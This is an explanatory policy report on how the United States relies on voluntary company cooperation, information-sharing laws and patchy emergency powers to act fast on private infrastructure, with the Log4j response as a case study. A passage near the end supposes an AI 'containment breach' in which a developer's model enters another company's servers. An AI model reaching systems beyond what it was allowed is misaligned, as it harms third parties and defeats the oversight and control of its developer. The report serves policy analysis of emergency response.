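# How the United States Relies on Voluntary Public-Private Cooperation for Fast Infrastructure Action, and Whether It Would Hold in an AI Emergency

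## What does voluntary coordination mean, and why does the United States depend on it?

Voluntary coordination is joint action between the government and companies in which a company may decline to take part without breaking the law. The United States depends on it because private companies own a large part of its critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, fuel, water, communications and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country. When an attack or a fault calls for action within hours, such as blocking malicious traffic, patching a flaw or taking a machine off the network, the people who can act usually work for a company, and the federal government usually asks them to act before it tries to order them to. Private companies also own the most capable artificial intelligence systems, so if one of these systems began to do serious damage, officials would probably start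 by asking its developer to slow it or shut it down.

The policy took shape in the 1990s. On 15 July 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13010, which set up a commission on protecting infrastructure "so vital" that its loss would weaken the country's defense or economy. The Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* lists the order's eight categories: telecommunications, electrical power, gas and oil storage and transport, banking and finance, transportation, water supply, emergency services and continuity of government. Police, fire services and continuity of government are public functions, but businesses make up all or part of the other six categories.

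### How much of it is in private hands

Nobody has shown a good basis for American officials' claim, repeated for two decades, that the private sector owns 85% of critical infrastructure. In Lawfare's *Is It Really 85 Percent?*, security lawyer Paul Rosenzweig reported finding no survey or census behind the figure, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was by then treating it as settled. In a later Lawfare article, *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, he traced it back as far as the 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security, which cited no source for it.

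Estimates of private ownership depend partly on what is counted. In a paper cited by Dale Peterson, who writes on the security of industrial systems, Azrilyant, Sidun and Dolashvili measured private ownership in non-nuclear energy, water and food. They calculated both the share of companies that are privately owned and the share of the population that private companies serve. The two shares can differ widely. For example, if a state has fifty small town-owned electric utilities and one investor-owned company that supplies most residents, its power supply is almost entirely public by number of utilities but mostly private by number of customers.

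So there is no single trustworthy percentage, and ownership varies a great deal by sector. Companies own almost all telephone and internet networks, while most large cities get their water from a public utility. For an official who needs a particular machine switched off tonight, who owns it matters far more than the national average.

### The directive of 1998

The partnership model dates from Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton issued in May 1998. A president can use such a directive to tell federal agencies what to do, but it cannot by itself impose duties on private firms.

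PDD-63 set a goal that any interruption of vital services should be "brief, infrequent, manageable" and confined to a small area. Under the full text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, federal agencies would handle national security and public health, while state and local governments would maintain order and minimum public services. Companies would keep the economy working and deliver essential telecommunications, energy, finance and transport. PDD-63 argued that neither government nor companies could remove the weaknesses alone, because an attacker would probably hit both commercial and government facilities.

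But the directive treated the two sides differently. Agencies had to write and carry out protection plans for infrastructure that the government ran itself. For everything else, the directive called for a dialogue with the private sector that would lead to a national plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*. In a fact sheet from the same month, a copy of which the Aerospace Corporation holds, the government said that industry's participation would be voluntary, that it would try to use market forces, and that federal agencies would set an example in protecting their own systems. It also promised a national center to warn of attacks and, by 2003, the ability to protect critical infrastructure from deliberate attacks. The Clinton Administration (1998) published an unclassified white paper on the policy and encouraged people in both sectors to share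 it.

A later directive, HSPD-7, superseded PDD-63, according to the EPA's *Presidential Decision Directives*. But later presidents kept the partnership.

### Asking, going to court, ordering

Fast action on privately owned systems can rest on three different legal footings.

*Voluntary coordination* means that companies consent to act at the government's request. Suppose federal analysts learn that attackers are controlling hijacked computers from a server in Ohio. They call the internet provider that connects the server and ask it to block the connection. The provider's engineers check the evidence and do so within the hour. The provider could have refused without breaking the law.

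*Court-backed action* is action that a company or agency starts by choice but carries out with a court order binding third parties. Suppose a software maker discovers that criminals control thousands of infected computers through forty web addresses. The company goes on its own initiative to a federal judge, who orders the firms that administer those addresses to hand them over. The firms must comply even though they had no part in the dispute.

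*Compelled action* is action that a statute, regulation or official order requires a company to take. Suppose malicious code is spreading through a regional grid's control equipment, and the secretary of energy orders a utility to disconnect two substations. The utility may object, but it faces enforcement if it refuses.

Real cases can fall between the first and the last of these. An official who could issue an order may ask instead, and the company knows that an order may follow if it refuses. A *backstop* is a credible power to compel a company that refuses a voluntary request. When there is a backstop, the word "voluntary" accurately describes the form of the request but not how much pressure the company is under.

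### What CISA can and cannot order

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, makes many of these requests. Most of its work with companies consists of collecting information, analyzing it and giving advice, rather than regulating them. Its statutory duties, published on govinfo, include receiving and analyzing information from private firms, police and intelligence agencies.

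CISA has one strong power, but it applies only within the federal government. Under federal information security law (*44 USC 3553* (2023)), the Department of Homeland Security can issue directives that civilian agencies must obey. A binding operational directive sets a standing rule, while an emergency directive requires quick action against a particular threat. In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. ExecutiveGov reported that it requires civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. These are exposed flaws that attackers already exploit, can attack automatically and can use to take full control of a system. Even within the government, this takes time to set up, so agencies got 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines.

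Emergency directives are not rare. CISA retired ten at once, all issued from 2019 to 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*. CISA had found that agencies had done the required work or that a standing directive now covered it.

These directives don't bind private companies or even the armed forces. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," the CISA official Chris Butera told AFCEA, an association for military and government technology, in June 2026. Butera hoped that other organizations would adopt the directives as good practice, and many firms watch them closely, since a three-day deadline for federal agencies suggests that a flaw is severe. CISA can subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device on critical infrastructure. It can then warn the owner, but it has no general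 power to make the owner patch the device or disconnect it.

### The powers to compel

Other officials do have powers to give orders to companies. Congress wrote them at different times for particular industries, and they fit together badly.

| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | Against whom | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, Communications Act | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also disaster or other national emergency | Operators of radio and wire networks | Little; Roosevelt invoked it over radio in 1941 |
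| Section 215A, Federal Power Act | Secretary of energy, after a written presidential finding | Grid security emergency | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure; grid reliability bodies | No confirmed order |
| Section 202(c), Federal Power Act | Secretary of energy | War or an electricity emergency | Operators of power plants and transmission lines | Yes, including repeated orders since May 2025 |
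| Defense Production Act, Title I | President and designated agencies | Need to promote the national defense | Businesses able to supply the goods or services | Yes, including for Covid-19 vaccines |
| Transport security directives | Head of the Transportation Security Administration | Immediate need to protect transport security | Airlines, railroads, pipeline operators and others | Yes, including for pipelines in 2021 |

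Section 706 is the most drastic. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* explains that it lets the president close radio stations, mobile networks and "any facility or station for wire communications", a telegraph-era phrase that the article interprets as covering the internet. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, quotes members of a Senate committee who took a similar view in 2010, that the president could "shut a network down". The conditions for using the section are loose. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" and that the president does not need Congress's approval. Still, closing a whole network is a clumsy way to deal with one infected server, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section "little used and largely forgotten".

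Section 215A is much closer to what a cyber emergency would need. Congress added it in 2015, and the Department of Energy (2018) wrote the rules for using it. According to Utility Dive, the trigger can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm. Under eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the president must first identify the emergency in writing. A council inside the Department of Energy then meets and makes recommendations, and the secretary issues the order. The secretary may skip the department's internal steps if the emergency demands it. An order lasts at most 15 days, and the president must make a new written finding for each renewal.

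The rules also show that even an order would depend heavily on the companies receiving it. Where time allows, the department will first consult the grid's owners and operators, because they know what can be switched off without causing a worse failure. It plans to deliver orders through the industry's coordinating bodies. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider an order it thinks is technically unworkable. If a company breaks a federal electricity rule by obeying an order, it is protected from liability under that rule unless it was grossly negligent.

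In August 2026 the president declared a national emergency over the high-voltage grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). A general declaration does not automatically trigger section 215A, which applies only if the president specifically identifies a grid security emergency.

In practice, officials use an older power over the grid, section 202(c), which lets the Department of Energy temporarily require "almost any change" to the electricity system's operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. For decades the department used it only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked. That changed in May 2025, according to the law review essay *The President and the Power Grid*, when the department ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep running a 63-year-old coal plant that was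 due to close in a week. State and federal regulators had already concluded that nobody needed the plant. The utility had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and its losses passed $100 million within months. The episode shows that an order can move a company quickly and at great expense. It also gives companies a reason to be wary of emergency powers, since Consumers Energy complied at once and is still arguing about who pays.

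Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a business to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders when national defense calls for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Other parts of the act offer loans and purchases, or let the government make voluntary agreements with industry. The contract power suits a shortage of vaccines or munitions, but it is awkward for making a company stop doing something. The Pentagon's ultimatum to the AI developer Anthropic still brought the act into an argument about AI (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

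The act is also temporary. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap spending bill, extended it to 11 December, and the stopgap became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the act by five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

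Transport security directives are the quickest of these powers to use. The Transportation Security Administration can issue one without the usual public comment period or a presidential declaration.

### Partly law, partly choice

Some of the reliance on cooperation is a legal necessity. A president who wants to command a private company generally needs a statute to stand on. The Supreme Court made that clear in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. If CISA wants a software firm to withdraw a faulty update tonight, it has no statute of that kind, so it asks. (How far the powers in the table reach an AI developer is a harder question, because Congress wrote all of them with other industries in mind.)

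But the gaps in the statutes are the result of decisions. Private ownership does not prevent the government from compelling companies to act. Investor-owned electric utilities must meet reliability standards, and since 2015 the government has been able to issue them emergency orders. Congress could create similar powers for other sectors, but it has sometimes reduced the government's powers instead, as in 1953, when it let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire. In Rosenzweig's view, leaders used the 85% figure as an implicit justification for leaving control with companies.

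There are good reasons to prefer requests to orders. A telephone call is faster than a presidential finding, and a company that expects orders may share less information. An engineer at the utility is also more likely than an official in Washington to know which switch is safe to open. These reasons are strongest when the company and the government want the same outcome, as they often do when a criminal is attacking the company's own network. They are weaker when acting would cost the company a great deal and the danger falls on other people. In most sectors, the government then has no order ready to issue if the company refuses.

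## How do companies and the government warn each other of threats?

Before the government can ask a company to block an address or switch off a machine, someone has to notice the threat and warn others. Usually a company does this, since most attacks arrive on private networks that the government doesn't monitor. In most cases the company can choose whether to warn anyone. Its two main channels are CISA's automated system and the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), usually run by their members, where firms in the same sector exchange threat warnings.

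### One warning, step by step

Suppose a bank notices that an office computer is sending files to an unfamiliar server. Its analysts trace the trouble to a fake invoice that an employee opened. This gives them several facts that other companies could use: the server's numerical address, the invoice sender's email address, and the malicious file's digital fingerprint (a short code that identifies that exact file). Security staff call these facts *indicators*.

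The analysts then remove the customers' names and account numbers that were on the infected computer, because the bank must take out any personal information it knows is not directly connected to the threat. They leave in the attacker's email address, which other firms need to filter their mail.

The bank can send the indicators to the financial sector's ISAC, to CISA or to both. CISA's channel is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service in which participants' computers exchange indicators in a standard format. According to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, software searches the bank's message for personal data and holds back anything doubtful so that a person can check it. CISA hides the bank's identity, adds a score that helps recipients decide how far to trust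 the indicator, and passes it to the other participants in real time.

A hospital in Oregon receives the server's address. If its administrators have set their firewall to act on high-scoring indicators, the firewall blocks the address immediately. Otherwise, an analyst may review it that afternoon, or nobody may review it at all. Automatic blocking can also cut the hospital off from harmless websites it uses, because they may be hosted at the same address.

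So a warning can cross the country in minutes, but only if people at both ends have chosen to take part, since the bank didn't have to send anything and the hospital doesn't have to block anything.

### The sector centers

PDD-63, the 1998 directive that began the partnership, encouraged companies to create a center for sharing warnings. Industries later built a separate center for each sector.

| Center | Members | Who pays |
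|---|---|---|
| Financial services (FS-ISAC) | Banks, insurers, investment and payment firms | Members, through dues |
| Electricity (E-ISAC) | Power companies in North America | The industry, through fees that the grid reliability body NERC collects |
| Health (Health-ISAC) | Hospitals, health insurers, drug and device makers | Members, through dues |
| Information technology (IT-ISAC) | Technology companies | Members, through dues |
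| Multi-state (MS-ISAC) | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Mostly the federal government until September 2025; now members |

An ISAC can send out warnings, run exercises and put a small hospital's only security engineer in touch with a colleague elsewhere who has already dealt with the same malware. It can expel a member that leaks confidential material, but it can't make members report an attack, install a patch or disconnect a machine.

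The electricity center comes closest to having enforcement power. It belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards. NERC can require utilities to report how they responded to its more serious alerts, although the steps it recommends are not mandatory. Utilities may not want to describe their weaknesses to colleagues of the people who fine them, so the center does not share what they tell it with NERC's enforcement staff.

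Utilities can also share threat information without writing a report. Under a Department of Energy program, devices at the edge of participating companies' networks collect indicators of cyber threats, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general compiled from reviews by seven parts of the government. Because companies agree to share in advance, they have one less decision to make during an attack.

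The multi-state center now charges for membership because it lost its funding from CISA. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, ran it largely on that money and offered free membership to state agencies, towns, schools and public utilities. CISA cut part of the funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the nonprofit on 30 September 2025. A large state can afford the fee, but a town with one part-time computer technician may well drop out, and many such towns run their own water systems.

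### What the 2015 sharing law protects

A company that sends a warning takes a legal risk. A customer might sue it for passing on private data, or a regulator might read the warning as an admission of poor security. Rivals that trade information might also attract an antitrust investigation. Congress dealt with these worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, here called the 2015 sharing law. (Many people call it "CISA 2015", although it is separate from the agency CISA.)

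The law covers two kinds of information. *Cyber threat indicators* are information that describes or identifies a threat, such as signs that someone is probing a network or a method of exploiting a flaw. *Defensive measures* are techniques or tools that detect, prevent or reduce a threat. A defensive measure must not damage or break into somebody else's computer without consent, so the Tennessee bank could share a filter that blocks the attacker's server but not a program that wipes it.

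In return for following the law's procedures, a company gets several protections:

- *Liability.* Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a company for monitoring its systems or for sharing or receiving indicators, under the text on GovInfo.
- *Antitrust.* Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other against attacks. The GovInfo text has an exception to this exemption, which keeps price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts illegal. (Whether AI companies could lawfully agree to pause together is a separate and harder matter.)
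- *Disclosure.* Journalists and litigants can't get the shared information through federal or state freedom of information laws, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains.
- *Regulatory use.* Regulators may not use a shared indicator to take action against a company's lawful activity, but they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

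The protections cover only the act of sharing. If the Tennessee bank had protected its customers' data poorly, those customers could still sue over the theft.

Congress also kept sharing voluntary. Under a clause headed "Anti-tasking restriction" in the GovInfo text, the law does not let agencies require a company to provide information, make a grant or contract depend on its sharing, or withhold warnings from firms that send none. The law also creates no duty to act on a warning, so the hospital in Oregon could ignore the server's address without breaking any rule in the 2015 sharing law.

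### A law on short extensions

Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, the same day the multi-state center lost its federal funding. A stopgap spending law revived it in November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before another spending law extended it to 30 September 2026. The September 2026 stopgap that extended the Defense Production Act also extended this law to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

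On 8 December 2026, the law was still in force, with three days left. That day, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap that would extend it to 19 March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* (Matishak, 2026).

Few people in Congress oppose the law. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to renew it through 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, who wants to add a provision barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, whose past contacts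 with those companies angered Paul. In November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They hoped to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul's chairmanship ends when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

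The Congressional Research Service warned that if the law's protections lapsed, companies might share less, and that the market for outside security services "may collapse", because the law expressly lets one firm monitor another's network. The effects of the lapses so far have been milder. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share. But the lapses were short, and the alliance's members are committed sharers, so they are the firms least likely to stop. A company with cautious lawyers that is deciding for the first time whether to join is probably more sensitive to an expiry date a few weeks away.

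### How well the automated system works

The best figures on how well Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) performs come from the Homeland Security inspector general's audits. They show that the volume of shared indicators swung widely and participation fell steeply.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
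| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024. Of the 105 participants in 2024, 87 were outside the federal government, very few compared with the many thousands of organizations that run critical infrastructure. The count somewhat understates the system's reach, because some participants are ISACs or security companies that can pass the warnings on.

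The volume of threat data shared through CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program depends heavily on single contributors. In 2022, one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. FedScoop reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. It also reported auditors' finding that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million items. If it leaves, most of the volume could disappear, as it did in 2022.

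Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information during 2019 and 2020. Most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A water utility can't tell from a bare numerical address whether the attacker using it targets water utilities, or whether blocking it would cut off a supplier. CISA has since added its trust score, but its officials told the later auditors that participants still struggled to pick out the warnings relevant to their own sector. Department of Energy officials described fatigue from the quantity of indicators, although DOE OIG (2026) found no sign that this had reduced sharing in 2023 and 2024.

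The private participants who gave their views to the Homeland Security auditors called AIS useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached had answered, and they may well be the keenest users. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately. The wider review by seven inspectors general found that sharing had improved. Privacy was one of the main objections to the law in 2015, and the review found no case in which agencies had passed on personal information unrelated to a threat. None of these checks measured how many attacks the warnings prevented, so they don't show whether the system is worth its running cost of about $1 million a month.

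Besides AIS, the FBI sends alerts to companies, and the Treasury started an automated feed for financial firms in May 2024. During a fast-moving attack, a phone call between two people who know each other may be more useful than a large volume of threat indicators. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) exists partly to make such calls easier.

Secrecy can also slow government warnings to companies. The government's most valuable knowledge about a foreign attacker may come from spying, in which case it can show the details only to people with security clearances. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024 it shared none, because it had concluded that the equipment and staff cost more than the results justified. The FBI can give company employees short-term access to classified information after a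 shortened background check, which would help in an emergency involving a company that had never needed clearances.

### Why companies hold information back

Companies and officials most often cite fear of legal trouble as the reason companies withhold threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk, but a company that reports an attack may still draw attention to failings that could lead to action by customers, shareholders or regulators.

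On 7 December 2026 the White House tried to reduce that fear with a memo telling regulators to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to encourage companies to share more, including about incidents that no law obliges them to disclose. They must also propose ways to shield companies that come forward (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. A memo can soften how federal agencies use their own powers, but only a legislature or a court can stop a private lawsuit.

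Companies also hesitate to share warnings for reasons that have little to do with law. News of an attack can frighten customers and lower a company's share price. Preparing threat indicators for outsiders takes up skilled staff when they are busiest. A warning mainly helps other firms, while the sender does the work and takes the risk, so each company has some reason to read others' warnings without sending its own.

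Federal agencies have no share price and much less to fear from lawsuits than companies do, but CISA officials told the inspector general that agencies, too, were reluctant to contribute to the collection that everyone can see. Some would share only with other agencies. Others didn't want to spend staff time on it or thought they had nothing new to offer. Since agencies hold back even with less to lose, better legal protection alone is unlikely to make companies share freely.

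Companies may also expect less in return than they used to. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now sends fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts to its staff and funding.

### Meetings behind closed doors

Indicators are useful once an attack has begun, but planning for one requires companies to share other information, such as how long a pipeline could operate without its computers. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided a legal framework for these talks from 2006. Federal law normally requires open meetings and public records when officials seek advice from a group of outsiders. CIPAC was exempt, so companies could discuss their weaknesses with officials and each other in private.

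The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in 2026 but does not protect participating companies from liability. The 2015 sharing law would protect them only in part. It would cover a company that shares a malicious file's fingerprint, but a company's admission that it would cope badly without its control room probably does not count as an indicator or a defensive measure, the two kinds of information the law protects. Companies are therefore likely to bring lawyers to ANCHOR-CI meetings and say less. Officials may then learn only during an emergency which systems a company can safely switch off.

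### A center for AI threats

AI developers could use the existing channels, and some large technology companies that build AI already belong to the IT-ISAC. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC to share information about AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure.

The 2015 sharing law doesn't mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The AI company is the victim of such an attack, and it has the same reasons as the bank in Tennessee to warn others.

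In a *containment breach*, an AI system reaches networks or computers that its developer meant to keep it from. Suppose a developer finds that its model has entered another company's servers. The developer holds the best indicators, such as the accounts the model used and the addresses it connected from. These would probably count as cyber threat indicators because they describe unauthorized access, in which case the 2015 sharing law would protect the developer for sending them. But the law wouldn't protect it from a lawsuit over what the model did. Unlike a bank warning others about someone else's crime, the developer would be documenting its own failure, and a sector center that relies on its members' goodwill couldn't make it report the breach.

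### From asking to requiring

Congress concluded that voluntary reporting left the government knowing too little. In 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires certain companies to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Congressional Research Service calls this a substantive change in how the government collects such information.

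Companies don't have to report until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. It then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and postponed it until at least May 2026.

CIRCIA supplements the 2015 sharing law. Under the older law, companies and the government can continually share indicators with one another, which may stop an attack before it succeeds. A CIRCIA report goes only from a company to the government, and only after an incident. Its 72-hour deadline is short for a legal filing, but an attack can spread in an afternoon. Congress could also require some companies to share indicators. The Congressional Research Service suggests cybersecurity firms, cloud providers, banks and hospitals as candidates.

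Congress also protected companies that report under CIRCIA. Regulators can't punish a company based solely on its report, and nobody can sue it for filing one. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, which the attorney general can enforce in court. But these powers only compel a company to share information. A company that reports on time has met its duty under CIRCIA, even if it leaves the affected machine running.

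## What does the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative do in an emergency?

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's program for working with companies to plan for and respond to cyber threats. In an emergency, CISA uses it to get engineers from competing firms and several federal agencies onto the same calls and chat channels. They compare what they are seeing, and CISA turns the results into advice for everyone else. JCDC has no power to give orders, so each company decides what to patch, block or switch off.

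### Why CISA created it

CISA announced JCDC on 5 August 2021. The SolarWinds breach had persuaded officials that they needed to work more closely with companies, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents. In that breach, which came to light in late 2020, hackers entered government and company networks through tampered updates to a common network-management program. JCDC's launch also followed a recommendation by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink the country's cyber defenses, Inside Cybersecurity reported.

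CISA (2021) wanted the new program to reduce risk before an incident and to unify defensive action during one. Nextgov's *CISA Stands Up Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* (2021) reported that it would start with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and with a framework for handling incidents at cloud companies.

Of the first nine companies to join the collaborative, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft rent out computing power; AT&T, Lumen and Verizon run networks; and CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks sell security services. If a server is attacking American businesses, there is a good chance that one of the nine hosts it, carries its traffic or protects one of its victims.

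### What a member agrees to

By 2024 JCDC had more than 300 member organizations. A company that wants to join writes to CISA, which looks for firms with relevant expertise or a good view of attacks. Members must send operational staff, such as threat analysts or incident responders, rather than lobbyists.

Joining creates few obligations. CISA describes a "reciprocal expectation of collaboration", under which members should share information and comment on what others share. The firmest requirement is that members must respect labels limiting how widely they may share a document. Membership doesn't affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, so CISA can't use contracts to reward helpful members or punish unhelpful ones. Members that share threat information can qualify for the protections of the 2015 sharing law.

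Most of the Collaborative's joint efforts involve no more than 20 organizations, because companies speak more freely in front of a few people they know. CISA keeps permanent Slack channels for particular sectors and opens temporary ones for particular emergencies. Each response plan has its own rules for activation, and CISA, another agency or a company may carry it out. A company could therefore help write a plan and still decline to carry out its part in an emergency.

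### The Log4j response, day by day

JCDC was four months old when it faced its first large emergency, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In late 2021 a security engineer discovered that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The attacker could type the line into a website's username box, for example. When Log4j recorded the failed login, it would treat the text as an instruction, fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

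The engineer, who worked for the Chinese company Alibaba, reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November. Apache's volunteers wrote the fix in public view, as open-source projects usually do, and had a test version ready by 6 December. On Thursday 9 December, shortly after 9 a.m. in Washington, the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. Reports of attacks also appeared on Twitter.

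Apache released its fix on Friday 10 December, earlier than it had planned. CISA urged users that day to install it. But attackers were already looking for vulnerable machines, and one technology company saw a jump in scanning less than two hours after the flaw became public.

JCDC held its first call on Saturday afternoon. Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks later told a Senate hearing that competitors joined the government on this "snap call" and shared "raw situational awareness", according to CyberScoop's *CISA’s new JCDC worked as intended, witnesses say at Senate hearing*. That is, they described what they were seeing before anyone had time to check it or write it up. The same day, CISA announced a JCDC senior leadership group to coordinate action, whose government participants included the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called on software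 makers to find and patch their affected products immediately, because their customers couldn't do it for them.

CISA opened several Slack channels for the emergency. On one, JCDC's main company partners and other large technology firms shared the methods and addresses that attackers were using. Federal agencies had a separate channel. One member told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the channels helped information flow in both directions, especially in the first days.

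On Monday 13 December, CISA held a national call for infrastructure operators. It also opened a website with advice and a public list of affected products. Operators needed the list because Log4j was built into software they had bought from others, so a hospital or water utility might run it without knowing. Outside researchers sent in many of the entries, and by January the list covered nearly 3,000 products.

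By Tuesday the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw. Researchers had also found a second serious flaw, and companies that had patched over the weekend had to patch again. Apache released further fixes on 18 and 28 December.

CISA issued an emergency directive on Friday 17 December that gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. On Monday 20 December nearly 5,000 people dialed in to another national call. Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity work, encouraged companies to read the directive and "consider taking similar measures themselves", according to CISA. Two days later CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint technical advice that drew on submissions from JCDC's members.

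The same flaw therefore led to an order for some organizations and a request to others:

| Who had to act | What the government did | Could they decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | Issued an emergency directive with a two-week deadline | No |
| JCDC's member companies | Asked for observations and analysis | Yes |
| Software makers | Urged them to patch products and warn customers | Yes |
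| Infrastructure operators | Gave advice through calls, a website and a product list | Yes |

On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission added some pressure by warning that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar flaws. This was only a partial backstop. The commission could pursue a shop that lost its customers' card numbers, but usually long after the event, and its warning did little to secure equipment that held no consumer data, such as a pump controller.

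### How much JCDC contributed

By January, nearly 20 technology companies had produced 14 analyses of the Log4j flaw and 17 sets of technical data through the shared channels, according to SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure*. CISA told the Cyber Safety Review Board that members had given it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. Some members also gave CISA material they never published, which it used in its own advice.

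Cisco's experience gives some idea of what the companies got in return. In 2014, Cisco took 50 days to identify all its products affected by Heartbleed, another flaw in widely used free software. With Log4j, it identified the affected products and had patches ready within 10 days. Brad Arkin, Cisco's security chief, told the Senate that information from JCDC showed which attacks were happening, so the company could decide what to protect first, according to FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* (2022). But Duo, a security firm that Cisco owns, reported that he gave most of the credit for the faster response to Cisco's better records of the software it used.

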